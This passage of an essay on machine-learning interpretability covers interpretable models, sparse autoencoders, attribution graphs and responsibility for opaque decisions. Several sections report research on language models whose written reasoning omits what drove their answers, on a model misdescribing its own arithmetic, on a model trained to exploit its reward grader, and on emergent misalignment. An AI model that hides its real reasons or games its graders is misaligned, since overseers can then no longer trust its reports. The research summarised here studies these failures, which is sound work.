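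These premises would matter less if simple models were usually much less accurate, because a hospital might reasonably accept an opaque model that saved more lives. So Rudin also claims that a simple model can usually match a complicated one when the data consist of meaningful, well-organised features. In her example, three if-then rules using only age, sex and number of past offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS. She also argues that if a great many different models are about equally accurate (the Rashomon effect), some of them are probably simple.

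The argument shows only that a simple model probably exists for a given task. It doesn't guarantee that one exists or that a builder can find it, but it does give her a reason to look. Rudin's conclusion is therefore strongest as a rule about the burden of proof, under which a company that wants to use an opaque model for bail or loans should first show that it tried simple models and that they did worse.

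### The asthma rule

The best-known example of what a readable model can reveal comes from pneumonia research. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), by Rich Caruana, Yin Lou and colleagues, describes a 1990s project to predict which patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the rest at home. A rule-learning program found that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. This was true in the data because hospitals had sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, where treatment lowered their risk. Using the rule to send them home would have put them in danger.

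A neural network was more accurate than the other models in the project, but the researchers decided not to use it on patients. It might have learned the asthma rule as well, and they couldn't tell what else it had learned from the same records.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a generalised additive model, or GAM, on pneumonia data. A GAM adds up a separate curve for each feature: score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … Each curve can take any shape, and a doctor can look at them one at a time. Their version also had terms for some pairs of features. The asthma pattern appeared again, but this time people could see and change it. If asthma contributes −0.3 to the log odds of death, for example, it multiplies the odds by 0.74, so a patient whose estimated risk would be 10% without asthma gets 7.6% with it. Setting the asthma term to zero restores the 10% and leaves all the other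 terms unchanged.

A post-hoc method such as SHAP might also have found the problem, by giving asthma a negative value for a patient who had it. Someone would still have had to check whether it did the same for other patients, because in a network the effect of asthma may depend on everything else in the record. The problem would also have been harder to fix, because if the builder deleted the asthma column, the network could recover much of the pattern from related facts, such as a prescription for an inhaler.

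Neither kind of model could have identified the pattern as dangerous. For that, someone had to know how hospitals treat people with asthma.

### Where simple models keep up

The usual reason for using complex models, as Lundberg and Lee give it, is that they are often the most accurate on large modern datasets. Kaur and colleagues say that GAMs can be as accurate as complex models such as boosted decision trees, which combine the results of many small trees. In their study, the GAM was right 90.7% of the time on the census data and the boosted trees 90.4%. Such a small difference on one dataset doesn't show that GAMs are better, but the builder would have gained no accuracy from the more complex model on that task.

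The two positions are compatible because they are about different data. A table of loan applicants or patients has columns, such as age and income, that already mean something, and their effects often add up in a fairly simple way. But a simple model that is as accurate as boosted trees may now be less accurate than the best method available. Noah Hollmann, Samuel Müller and colleagues reported in 2025 that TabPFN, a network trained in advance on millions of artificial tables, was more accurate than boosted trees on tables of up to 10,000 rows.

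Simple models do much worse on images, because the effect of one pixel depends on the others, as in the digit reader. If the writer moves a digit slightly to the right, every curve in a GAM receives the value meant for its neighbour. Adding terms for pairs of pixels doesn't help much, because even an 8 by 8 image has 2,016 pairs and a pen stroke covers more than two pixels. Text has the same problem, because the effect of "bad" changes when "not" comes before it. A model with a simple form can also be hard to read, like the spam filter with its 1,899 word weights.

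*This Looks Like That* (2019), by Chaofan Chen, Oscar Li and colleagues, including Rudin, describes an image network designed to be partly interpretable. It identifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of training photographs. A person can see that the network matched one wing to another, but may not know whether it matched their colour or their shape, because deep layers still compute the similarity. To find out, a builder needs methods that examine the network's interior.

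### Reasons in words

A language model used as a classifier can give reasons for its label if the prompt asks for them. A borrower can read these reasons without knowing what a SHAP value is. But the model generates them the same way it generates any other text, and they may omit what decided the label.

In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) asked seven language models for counterfactuals. The models classified records with two to four features, such as a patient's age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol. With so few features, the researchers could run a model on every possible record and find the smallest change that flipped its decision.

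The changes the models proposed usually flipped the decision, but were much larger than necessary. To raise a house's predicted price above $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 proposed the largest house in the dataset 46% of the time, with 10,000 square feet and the maximum number of floors, bedrooms and bathrooms. Averaged over models and tasks, only 2.9% of the answers were the smallest change that would flip the decision. When the researchers explicitly asked for the smallest change, this rose to 14.9%, but many of the proposed changes were now too small to flip the decision. On a task about income, the share that flipped it fell from 97% to 36%.

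In a more recent study, *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) had ten models classify film reviews and pairs of sentences, then edit each text to change their own answer. The share of edits that worked rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size. Mayne and colleagues saw no clear link between a model's general ability and its results, but they set a harder task. Replacing "terrible" with "great" will change a model's answer on most film reviews, and the model can find that edit without locating the exact point at which its answer would change.

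Kalyvas and colleagues also asked the models to identify the key evidence before editing. The edits became smaller and closer to the passages that people had marked as important, but fewer of them changed the model's answer. The explanations looked better by human standards but described the model less accurately. The models came from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, which are now old, so the exact figures may not apply to current systems.

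Other researchers study reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through a problem in many written steps before answering. To test whether those steps give a complete account of the reasoning, the researchers ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the change, so the written steps should mention it.

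Chua and Evans (2025) used this test in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 described its influence in 59% of the cases where the answer switched. A comparable model without the reasoning training did so in 7%. Rates were lower for other hints, and when the user asked "Are you sure?", almost no model mentioned the question as a reason for changing its answer. Later in 2025, Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues reported rates of 39% for DeepSeek-R1 and 25% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet across six kinds of hint.

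Chua and Evans suggest that training may encourage models to leave out the hint. They had GPT-4o score pairs of responses, as a stand-in for the automated graders used to train many language models. It gave higher scores to responses that omitted the hint, perhaps because deferring to a professor looks less convincing than arguing directly for the answer. The evidence is indirect, since they had no access to the graders that companies used.

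Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to twelve models whose weights are public, using 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong option. When a model switched its answer, its reasoning acknowledged the hint 39.7% to 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. The models' reasoning acknowledged a supposedly stolen answer key 79% of the time, but a claim that the model had chosen the same option in an earlier conversation only 36% of the time.

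The rates also depend heavily on how researchers score the text. Two of Young's scoring methods gave overall rates of 70% and 83%, and for one model, Qwen3.5-27B, they gave 68% and 99%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75% in Young's study, nearly twice the figure from Chen and colleagues. Young suggests that more explicit hints and a looser definition of acknowledgement may partly explain the difference. Quoting any of these numbers as a model's honesty rate would be a mistake.

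The difference between the reasoning and the final answer is harder to attribute to scoring. In a rough keyword count, about 88% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only about 29% of the final answers did. Young interprets this as models suppressing what they recognise. A simpler possibility is that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, a borrower who sees only the final answer usually won't see the hint mentioned.

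The problem also occurs without planted hints, which are artificial. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that give the same answer to two contradictory questions and justify it with a different argument each time. Models trained to reason did better but still sometimes gave unfaithful explanations.

According to *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026), when a model is less certain of its final answer, that answer tends to be less faithful to the written reasoning. This held for every model and dataset tested, with rank correlations between 0.33 and 0.80. Correctness had no consistent connection with faithfulness, so a bank couldn't use its model's accuracy to judge the model's reasons. The reasons may also be least reliable for applicants near the cutoff, who are among the people most likely to ask for them.

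## Finding and naming the categories inside a neural network

A language model's written reasons can leave out what decided its answer, so some researchers examine the activity inside the network instead. When a network processes a case, every unit in a layer outputs a number, and the list of those numbers is the layer's activation vector. In a spam filter, a layer with 100 units produces 100 numbers for each email. The filter's builder can print them all, but it is hard to find out whether any pattern in them matches something she could name, such as "mentions a courier".

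### Probes and concept vectors

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on the activation vectors of a trained network. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio proposed the method in 2016. To look for information about couriers in a layer, the builder labels some emails by whether they mention one, records the layer's activations for each email, and fits a weighted sum that predicts the label, leaving the network's own weights unchanged. If the probe does well on new emails, the layer carries information about couriers that a weighted sum can extract. Banerjee and colleagues used a probe when they froze a network trained to detect disease and trained a new last layer to predict race.

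A probe's weights also define a direction in the space of activations, which researchers call a concept vector. Another way to get one is to subtract average activations. Suppose a layer has two units whose average outputs are (3, 1) for emails that mention couriers and (1, 1) for all other emails. The difference, (2, 0), is a concept vector for couriers.

In 2018, Been Kim, Martin Wattenberg and colleagues introduced TCAV, a method that uses concept vectors to measure whether a concept affects a classifier's output. To test whether stripes matter to the category "zebra", they trained a probe to separate pictures of striped things from random pictures, and took the direction that leads most directly from the random pictures to the striped ones. For each zebra photograph, they then calculated whether a small step in that direction would raise the network's score for "zebra". If it would do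 so for 90 of 100 photographs, the TCAV score is 0.9.

The second step is necessary because a network can carry information that doesn't affect its output. Suppose the last hidden layer of a pneumonia network has two units. One responds to shadows on the lung and the other to the hospital's metal token, and the output is 3 times the first plus 0 times the second. A probe could identify the hospital perfectly, but changing the second unit would never change a diagnosis. In 2021, Abhilasha Ravichander, Yonatan Belinkov and Eduard Hovy showed that this happens in real networks by using probes to recover grammatical properties of sentences from networks trained on tasks for which those properties were useless.

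To find out whether a network uses some information, a researcher has to change its activations and see whether the output changes. This test can also mislead, because the edited activations may be unlike any the network normally produces. Probes, like the tests for shortcuts, detect only what researchers thought to look for.

### Three features in two dimensions

The builder could try to find unexpected categories by looking at one unit at a time, but many units respond to several unrelated things. Nelson Elhage, Tristan Hume and colleagues studied a possible reason, the superposition hypothesis, in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). The hypothesis is that a network can represent more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap.

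Two units are enough to show how this works. Suppose a spam filter represents three features by directions 120 degrees apart:

| Feature | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Courier | 1 | 0 |
| Invoice | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Lottery | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A feature's reading is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by the matching number in the feature's row, with a negative total counted as zero. An email that is only about an invoice has activations of −0.5 and 0.87. The reading is 1 for "invoice" and zero for the other two features, so three features fit into two units without error.

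Features interfere with each other when they occur together. An email about a courier and an invoice has activations of 0.5 and 0.87, and both features read 0.5 instead of 1. If an email has all three features, the activations cancel out, and the filter can't distinguish it from an email with none. Superposition therefore works best when features are sparse, meaning that few are present in any one case. A network with thousands of units also has room for a huge number of directions at nearly right angles, which interfere with each other much less.

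Unit 1 has no sensible name in this example because it goes up for couriers and down for both invoices and lotteries. The builder needs a method that recovers the directions to find the features. Such a method may not be enough for every concept. Joshua Engels and colleagues found in 2024 that some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction can capture.

### Training a dictionary

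The usual method for recovering the directions is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations from a few features in a long list called a dictionary. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model that Anthropic was selling at the time.

The autoencoder's input is an activation vector x, taken from the middle of the language model as it reads a token (a word or part of a word). The first layer computes how active each feature is, and the second multiplies each feature's direction by its activity and adds up the results:

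fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · x + cᵢ)

x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here fᵢ(x) is the activity of feature i, dᵢ is its direction, and x̂ is the reconstruction. Training sets the weights wᵢ, the directions dᵢ and the constants b and cᵢ so as to minimise the average of this loss:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second penalises activity, with a weight λ that the researcher chooses. The penalty includes the length of the direction, ‖dᵢ‖, because otherwise training could shrink the penalty by making the activities tiny and the directions very long.

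For example, suppose x is (2, 0) and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each of length 1. The autoencoder can reproduce x exactly by giving the first feature an activity of 2, or by giving each of the other two about 1.67. With λ at 0.1, the penalty is 0.2 for the first solution and about 0.33 for the second. Training therefore favours the solution with one active feature, but the loss does not depend on whether that feature means anything to a person.

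Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were "dead", or never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which left about 12 million in use.

Even 12 million features did not cover everything the model had learned. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the boroughs of London, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. They report that the rarer a concept is in the text, the larger the dictionary must be to include a dedicated feature for it.

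### How a feature gets a name

Like the shop's clusters of customers, the features come out of training with numbers instead of names. Feature 31,164,353 in the largest dictionary was most active on passages about the Golden Gate Bridge. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the researchers had trained the dictionary only on text. People can name a feature like this by reading the passages that activate it most. For millions of features, researchers have a language model read the passages and propose a name.

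Templeton and colleagues tested their names for features in two ways. First, they had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well a name fit the passages that activated the feature, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). Then they changed the feature's activity and observed what the model wrote. When they held the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model wrote that it was the bridge. This is strong evidence that the feature affects what the model writes about the bridge, rather than just being active when the bridge is mentioned.

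Neither the ratings nor the intervention shows how many passages that fit the name the feature misses. The ratings measure something like precision, since they cover only passages on which the feature is active. If a feature is active on 100 passages, all about the bridge, its name will get a perfect rating even if the feature is inactive on 300 other passages about the bridge. A builder who used the feature to detect passages about the bridge would miss three-quarters of them.

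A name can also suggest more than the tests support. Templeton and colleagues found features in the dictionary that they associated with deception and power-seeking, but they warn against reading much into the existence of these features, because a model can represent lies without being disposed to tell them.

### From features to the steps of a computation

A dictionary describes the activity at one point in a network but not how the network gets from there to its answer. In March 2025 Anthropic published a method, called attribution graphs, for tracing these steps. Each graph covers a single prompt. Its nodes are features in successive layers, and its arrows estimate how much each feature contributed to the next. When a model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for "Texas" came between those for "Dallas" and the answer, "Austin". Replacing the Texas features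 with features for California changed the answer to "Sacramento".

Willison (2025), in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, a blog post on the research, highlights another result, that the model used similar circuits for the same prompt in three languages. The graphs also showed that the model gave a wrong account of its own arithmetic. When it added 36 and 59, one path estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the standard school method of carrying the 1.

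Anthropic's researchers said that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Researchers can publish just those cases, but a bank that had to explain 1,000 refusals might get usable graphs for only about 250, if its cases were like the researchers' prompts. The graphs also describe a more readable stand-in for the network, with extra terms for what the stand-in gets wrong. Rudin's objection to stand-in models therefore applies here too, though the researchers could check individual steps by intervening in the original network.

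### Searching for faults

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Miles Wang, Tom Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI studied why training a model on a narrow set of bad answers makes it hostile on other subjects. They compared how active the features in a dictionary were before and after the training. One feature that had become more active normally responded to quotations from morally dubious characters, and they named it "toxic persona". Increasing its activity made the original model behave badly, and reducing it made the retrained model behave better. The training had apparently strengthened a category that the model already had. Unlike with a probe, the researchers didn't need to guess the category in advance.

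Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested such tools in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a language model to exploit flaws in the automated system that scored its answers, for example by adding chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three found the hidden objective, but the fourth, which could only exchange messages with the model, did not. The successful teams could search the training data as well as the model's interior, so the exercise doesn't show how much the dictionary of features contributed by itself.

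In March 2025, Lewis Smith, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team compared ways to detect harmful requests, including ones phrased differently from those in the training set. An ordinary probe on the raw activations detected them almost perfectly. Probes restricted to a few features from a sparse autoencoder did clearly worse on the unfamiliar requests. As a result, the team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Subhash Kantamneni, Joshua Engels and colleagues also found that sparse autoencoder features gave no consistent advantage over simpler methods across 113 datasets.

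People who work on dictionaries can reply that these tests favour the probe, because the researchers already knew what they were looking for and had labels for it. In the OpenAI study and the audit, nobody told the investigators which category mattered. A defender might say that researchers who already suspect a category, such as couriers, can check for it without a dictionary, but may need one to suspect it in the first place. This reply is fair and limits what the DeepMind result shows, but it assumes that the features belong to the model and not to the method that extracted them.

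### Whose features are they?

Researchers choose the number of features in a dictionary, as they choose the number of clusters in k-means, and the choice affects which features appear. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Patrick Leask, Bart Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared dictionaries of different sizes and found that larger ones contained some features that the smaller ones had missed altogether. They also trained a second autoencoder on the directions in a dictionary, and it split a feature for Einstein, for example, into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Nothing in the model determines whether Einstein is one category or a combination of several.

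The features a dictionary finds also depend partly on chance. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported in 2025 that two large dictionaries trained on the same model and text, but with different random starting weights, shared only about 30% of their features. More training text may not solve this. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) concludes that a dictionary can behave as it should even if its features are not reproducible.

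Features can be given names that seem to work even when the network has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. Another model named a sample of the features, then used each name to judge whether the words marked in a passage were ones that activate the feature. In many settings, the names worked about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones. The most likely explanation is that text is itself highly structured, and random weights preserve some of that structure.

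However, features in later layers of the trained networks tended to respond to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while features in the random networks mostly continued to respond to only one word or a few. A name such as "the word 'bridge'" can therefore be quite accurate and still give no information about what training produced. Heap and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely compare their results with those from a random network, much as Adebayo and colleagues did for saliency maps.

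In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used trained networks but restricted how parts of the autoencoder could learn. For example, they fixed the features' directions at random, or let them move only a limited distance from random starting points.

| Measure (higher is better) | Partly random dictionaries | Fully trained dictionaries |
|---|---|---|
| How well names predict activity | 0.87 | 0.90 |
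| Detecting known concepts with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

These figures are weaker evidence against trained dictionaries than they seem, at least for the version with limited movement, which matched the trained dictionary's naming scores. Each direction in that version had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a direction can meet that rule and still have a similarity of 0.6 with a real feature at right angles to the starting point, so the "random" dictionaries may have learned quite a lot.

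Korznikov and colleagues also ran an experiment that is harder to explain away. They made artificial activations in 100 dimensions from 3,200 known features, some common and most rare, so they could check which features an autoencoder recovered. Three of the four types of autoencoder they tried recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the fourth recovered 43%. All four accounted for about 71% of the variance, slightly better than the minimum Templeton and colleagues reported for Claude 3 Sonnet. The recovered features were almost all among the most common. That is discouraging for a builder worried about a rare failure, although real activations may be easier or harder to decompose than these.

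Better autoencoders might help, but researchers need a reliable way to recognise them. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six standard measures of quality and found that two should not be used. In some settings, scores on both worsened as the autoencoder trained. When he compared four similar designs, several measures ranked a different one first for each of three random seeds. Even the most reliable measure, which used the 113 datasets from Kantamneni and colleagues' work, was poor at separating similar designs. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variation in scores based on automatic naming to choices in the scoring pipeline.

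Changing the bridge feature had a specific and repeatable effect, so none of this makes it an illusion. But a list of named features is weaker evidence than it seemed in 2024. A builder should trust a name only after an intervention supports it, and should not treat the list as an inventory of the model's categories.

### Starting from the words

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), published by Anthropic researchers in July 2026, describes a method that avoids the naming step. The method starts with the model's vocabulary and looks for the direction that goes with each word. For every layer, the researchers calculate how a small change in the activations would affect the model's chance of producing each word, immediately or later, and average this over 1,000 prompts. They call the result the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical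 term for such a table of effects. Applying the lens to an activation vector gives a ranked list of words that the model is disposed to say.

The list often contains words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the model completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", "spider" ranks high in the middle layers. Swapping the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated middle step, these swaps produced the intended new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in two larger models.

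The same technique gives a clear example of information that is present but unused. When the model read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" ranked high whatever the task. The researchers then swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model now answered "French" when asked for the passage's language, and "Victor Hugo" when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. A builder who had only found "Spanish" with a probe could not have known which of these behaviours depended on it.

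The lens can read only a small part of the network's activity, since the directions for words accounted for less than 10% of the variance in the activations at any layer. But those directions affected the model's answers more than that figure suggests. The researchers made concept vectors by subtraction and split each into a part that the lens could express in words and a remainder. The first part had only 6% to 7% of the variance, but swapping it put the intended word among the model's five most likely answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder.

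The result is less encouraging for classification. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active word directions at each position, across a range of layers. The model's accuracy fell sharply on questions that needed an unspoken middle step, but it sorted texts into positive and negative about as well as before. The researchers did not remove directions for words the model was about to say, so a direction for the label itself could have survived. Even so, a builder who uses a language model to sort reviews can't assume that the model sorted them using the words in the lens.

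Gurnee and colleagues list other limits. The lens can identify only concepts that are single tokens, so "prompt injection" (hidden instructions planted in a text) appears as two separate words. It shows which concepts are active but not how they relate. At some positions the top words make no sense, and in roughly the first third of the layers the lists are mostly noise.

Anthropic invited outside experts to respond before publication. One of them, Neel Nanda, leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind. He reports in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) that he reproduced the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, whose weights are public. He expects the lens to be useful mainly for suggesting hypotheses, expects many false positives, and would not be surprised if it failed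 to help in any given investigation. His team had published the negative results on sparse autoencoders sixteen months earlier, which makes his support somewhat more credible.

### Categories without names

Whatever the method, the names must come from human language, which may have no good match for some of a network's categories. Humphreys calls this problem in science representational opacity, and Ratti gives an example from psychiatry. Specialists typically help choose the features that a program takes from brain scans, such as the thickness of the cortex. If a deep network instead builds the features by passing filters over the image, a psychiatrist may be unable to say whether they correspond to anything psychiatrists consider relevant.

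In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose inventing words. They assume that people and machines have different concepts, and treat understanding a model as a communication problem. A good new word would be general enough to reuse and precise enough to be informative. To demonstrate, they taught a language model one new word that controls the length of its answers and another that makes its answers more varied.

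The demonstration supports half of the proposal. It shows that builders can attach a new word to a behaviour and use that word to control it, but "length" and "variety" are ideas people already had. Someone could learn to use a word for an alien concept in the same way, by typing it and seeing what happened, and still be unable to say which cases it covered.

Chess provides better evidence that people can learn a machine's concepts. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut, Nenad Tomašev and colleagues studied AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play better than any human. They extracted concept vectors from its network and kept those that seemed to be missing from human games and that a second network could learn from examples. Then they showed four grandmasters positions illustrating the concepts, along with AlphaZero's moves, and tested them on new positions.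 All four found AlphaZero's moves more often than before, having learned the concepts from examples without agreed names for them.

The study had only four players, and some of their improvement may have come from practice with that kind of puzzle. The researchers also discarded concepts that the second network couldn't learn. Their result shows that some of the best players in the world can learn some unfamiliar categories, but not how many categories are teachable, or whether a loan officer could learn a bank's categories with the time and examples available to her.

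The difficulty might shrink by itself if networks come to represent the world in similar ways. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung and colleagues suggest that networks trained on different kinds of data are approaching a common model of the reality behind that data. They checked whether items that a network trained on images placed close together were also close together in a network trained on text. Agreement was higher for more capable language models. But the highest agreement was only about 0.16 out of 1, meaning that, on average, fewer than two of an item's ten nearest neighbours in one network were also among its ten nearest in the other.

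Even if networks agreed closely with each other, they might not agree with people. In chest X-rays, Gichoya and colleagues' networks all detected signs of race that the radiologists could not see.

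## Responsibility for decisions nobody can fully explain

A hospital or parole board may have to act on a classifier's output before anyone has named the classifier's internal categories, and some of the resulting decisions will be wrong. Philosophers disagree about who is to blame for these mistakes and about what an institution owes the people it classifies when nobody can fully explain the output.

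In 2016 Brent Mittelstadt and colleagues sorted the ethical concerns that algorithms raise under six headings. *The Ethics of Algorithms* (2021), by Tsamados, Aggarwal and colleagues, updated that work and kept the headings. Three are about the evidence an algorithm supplies. It may be inconclusive because a correlation doesn't establish a cause, inscrutable because nobody can see how the data led to the output, or misguided because the data or the builders' assumptions were biased. Two more headings cover unfair outcomes and "transformative effects", such as a loss of privacy or of control over one's own choices. The last, traceability, covers the difficulty of finding out what caused a harm and who is responsible for it.

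Opacity is a problem of inscrutable evidence, but it also makes unfairness harder to detect and harm harder to trace. Removing opacity doesn't make a model fair, because people can understand an input and still object to it. For example, COMPAS, the program that predicts reoffending, considers whether a defendant's friends have criminal records. Tsamados and colleagues report the worry that this creates a vicious circle, in which people with convicted friends are more likely to go to prison, which raises their own friends' scores.

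### Two classifiers with the same record

Two cases make the arguments easier to compare. Suppose two opaque classifiers performed equally well in trials. One looks for cancer in biopsy images. The other predicts whether a prisoner will commit a violent offence within two years of release, and the authorities released every prisoner in its trial. The figures are invented, and much better than a real parole score would achieve.

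| Result in the trial | Tumour classifier | Parole score |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly flagged | 99 patients with cancer | 99 prisoners who went on to offend |
| Wrongly flagged | 90 healthy patients | 90 prisoners who did not offend |
| Missed | 1 | 1 |
| Correctly cleared | 810 | 810 |

Each classifier correctly classifies 909 of 1,000 people, but 90 of the 189 people it flags (48%) are flagged wrongly. The hospital gives flagged patients a second test, while the parole board keeps flagged prisoners in prison.

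### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that there may be nobody we can justly blame for some of the harm that learning machines cause. His argument has four steps:

1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for what a machine does only if she knew the relevant facts and had enough control over its behaviour.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody meets this condition. The manual specifies how the machine will behave, so an operator who follows it accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine departs from the specification, the manufacturer is responsible.
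3. A learning machine's behaviour depends on its examples and surroundings, so neither its makers nor its operators can predict or control what it will do in a particular case.
4. For some of the harm it causes, therefore, nobody meets the condition.

One of Matthias's examples is a lung cancer classifier for rural areas that have no senior pathologist. Its builders made missed cancers very unlikely by accepting more false alarms. He thinks it would be unjust to blame the programmer for a false alarm, since the programmer chose the less dangerous kind of error and everyone knew the machine's limits. Another example is a lift system that keeps learning after it is sold and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor.

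The lift supports the claim about prediction better than the tumour classifier does, because the lift's settings may have changed since anyone last tested it. If a hospital freezes its classifier's weights, the builder can test the same model that patients will get. She will know that it flags about 90 healthy people in every 1,000, though not which ones. Matthias says in a footnote that such statistics don't guarantee against errors and so don't help to settle who is responsible. He is right that knowing them doesn't make the builder blameworthy for one patient's false alarm, but people can be responsible for imposing a risk without knowing whom it will harm. A company that sells 1,000 kettles, knowing that ten will leak boiling water, is responsible for that risk even if it doesn't know which ten.

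Ignorance is also a poor excuse if a person could easily have found out. Müller points out that criminal courts consider what someone should have known at the time as well as what she believed. DeGrave and colleagues showed that Covid-19 models relied on the letters on X-ray films, so a builder who now sells a similar model without checking for this is negligent, even if her model doesn't have the fault.

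The claim about control has a similar weakness. Builders and hospitals can't control each output, but they decide whether to use the classifier. Matthias concedes that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising the dangers. He treats this as a separate matter and adds that there might have been no safe system to sell instead. If that lessens the blame, how much remains depends on the alternatives. In a clinic without a pathologist, the alternative to the classifier may be no diagnosis. A parole board can read the prisoner's file and interview her, or use a few simple rules, so it can't say it had no choice.

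The person who uses a system's output can sometimes catch its mistakes. Wood and Rebera (2026) argue in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* that people can use opaque systems responsibly if they have good judgement and know enough about what the systems do. Their examples are mostly military. In one, a system flags an unarmed man as a threat, and a person reviewing the footage sees that he has no weapon. She can stop the error without knowing why the system made it. If the system were part of a weapon that attacked targets by itself, there might be nobody who could intervene.

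Wood and Rebera's proposal suits the tumour classifier better than the parole score, because a pathologist can examine the tissue, but a parole board member has no way to check whether someone will commit a crime. They also treat judgement as a finite resource, so even the hospital shouldn't rely on careful review if one pathologist has to check hundreds of flagged slides a day.

### Answering for a mistake without deserving blame

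Blame is only one part of responsibility. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish gaps in culpability (roughly, who deserves blame), moral accountability (who can explain their actions to the people affected), public accountability (which officials answer to the public) and active responsibility (who works to prevent harm). A builder who could not have predicted a medical model's false alarm can still investigate it, compensate the patient and try to prevent another.

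Tsamados and colleagues describe a proposal by Luciano Floridi that goes further, assigning full responsibility by default to everyone who helped cause a harm, whatever they intended. This default could be overridden. Its purpose is to get mistakes corrected, not to punish people. Floridi draws on strict liability in law, under which a company may have to pay for harm even if it wasn't at fault.

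Some philosophers think the usual problem is that many people are responsible for the same harm. With the parole score, they could include the person who chose what it predicts, the company that sold it and the board that uses it. But each of them can then blame the others, or the software. Tsamados and colleagues discuss "agency laundering", in which people distance themselves from a wrong by blaming an algorithm. In their example, journalists found that Facebook let advertisers target a category of users called "Jew hater", which had more than 2,200 members. Facebook said that algorithms had created the category from what users had entered, and that it had never intended or anticipated such a use. Even if that was true, Facebook had decided to offer advertisers categories that an algorithm had created from users' own words.

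These replies make Matthias's gap much narrower. Suppose a builder tested her tumour classifier carefully and published its error rates, and a rural clinic used it because there was no pathologist there. A healthy patient gets a false alarm and spends a month in fear, and it is hard to name anyone who deserves blame.

It may also be unnecessary. *Responsibility Gaps* defines a gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility leading theories can assign and how much robust intuitions suggest somebody should bear. If we don't feel that anyone deserves blame for the patient's month of fear, there is no gap. Matthias himself describes a technician who loses a remote-controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm, and says that in such cases society blames nobody and shares the cost. The patient may also be the victim of an accident, in which case the health service owes her help even though no one is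 at fault.

### The right to know the rules

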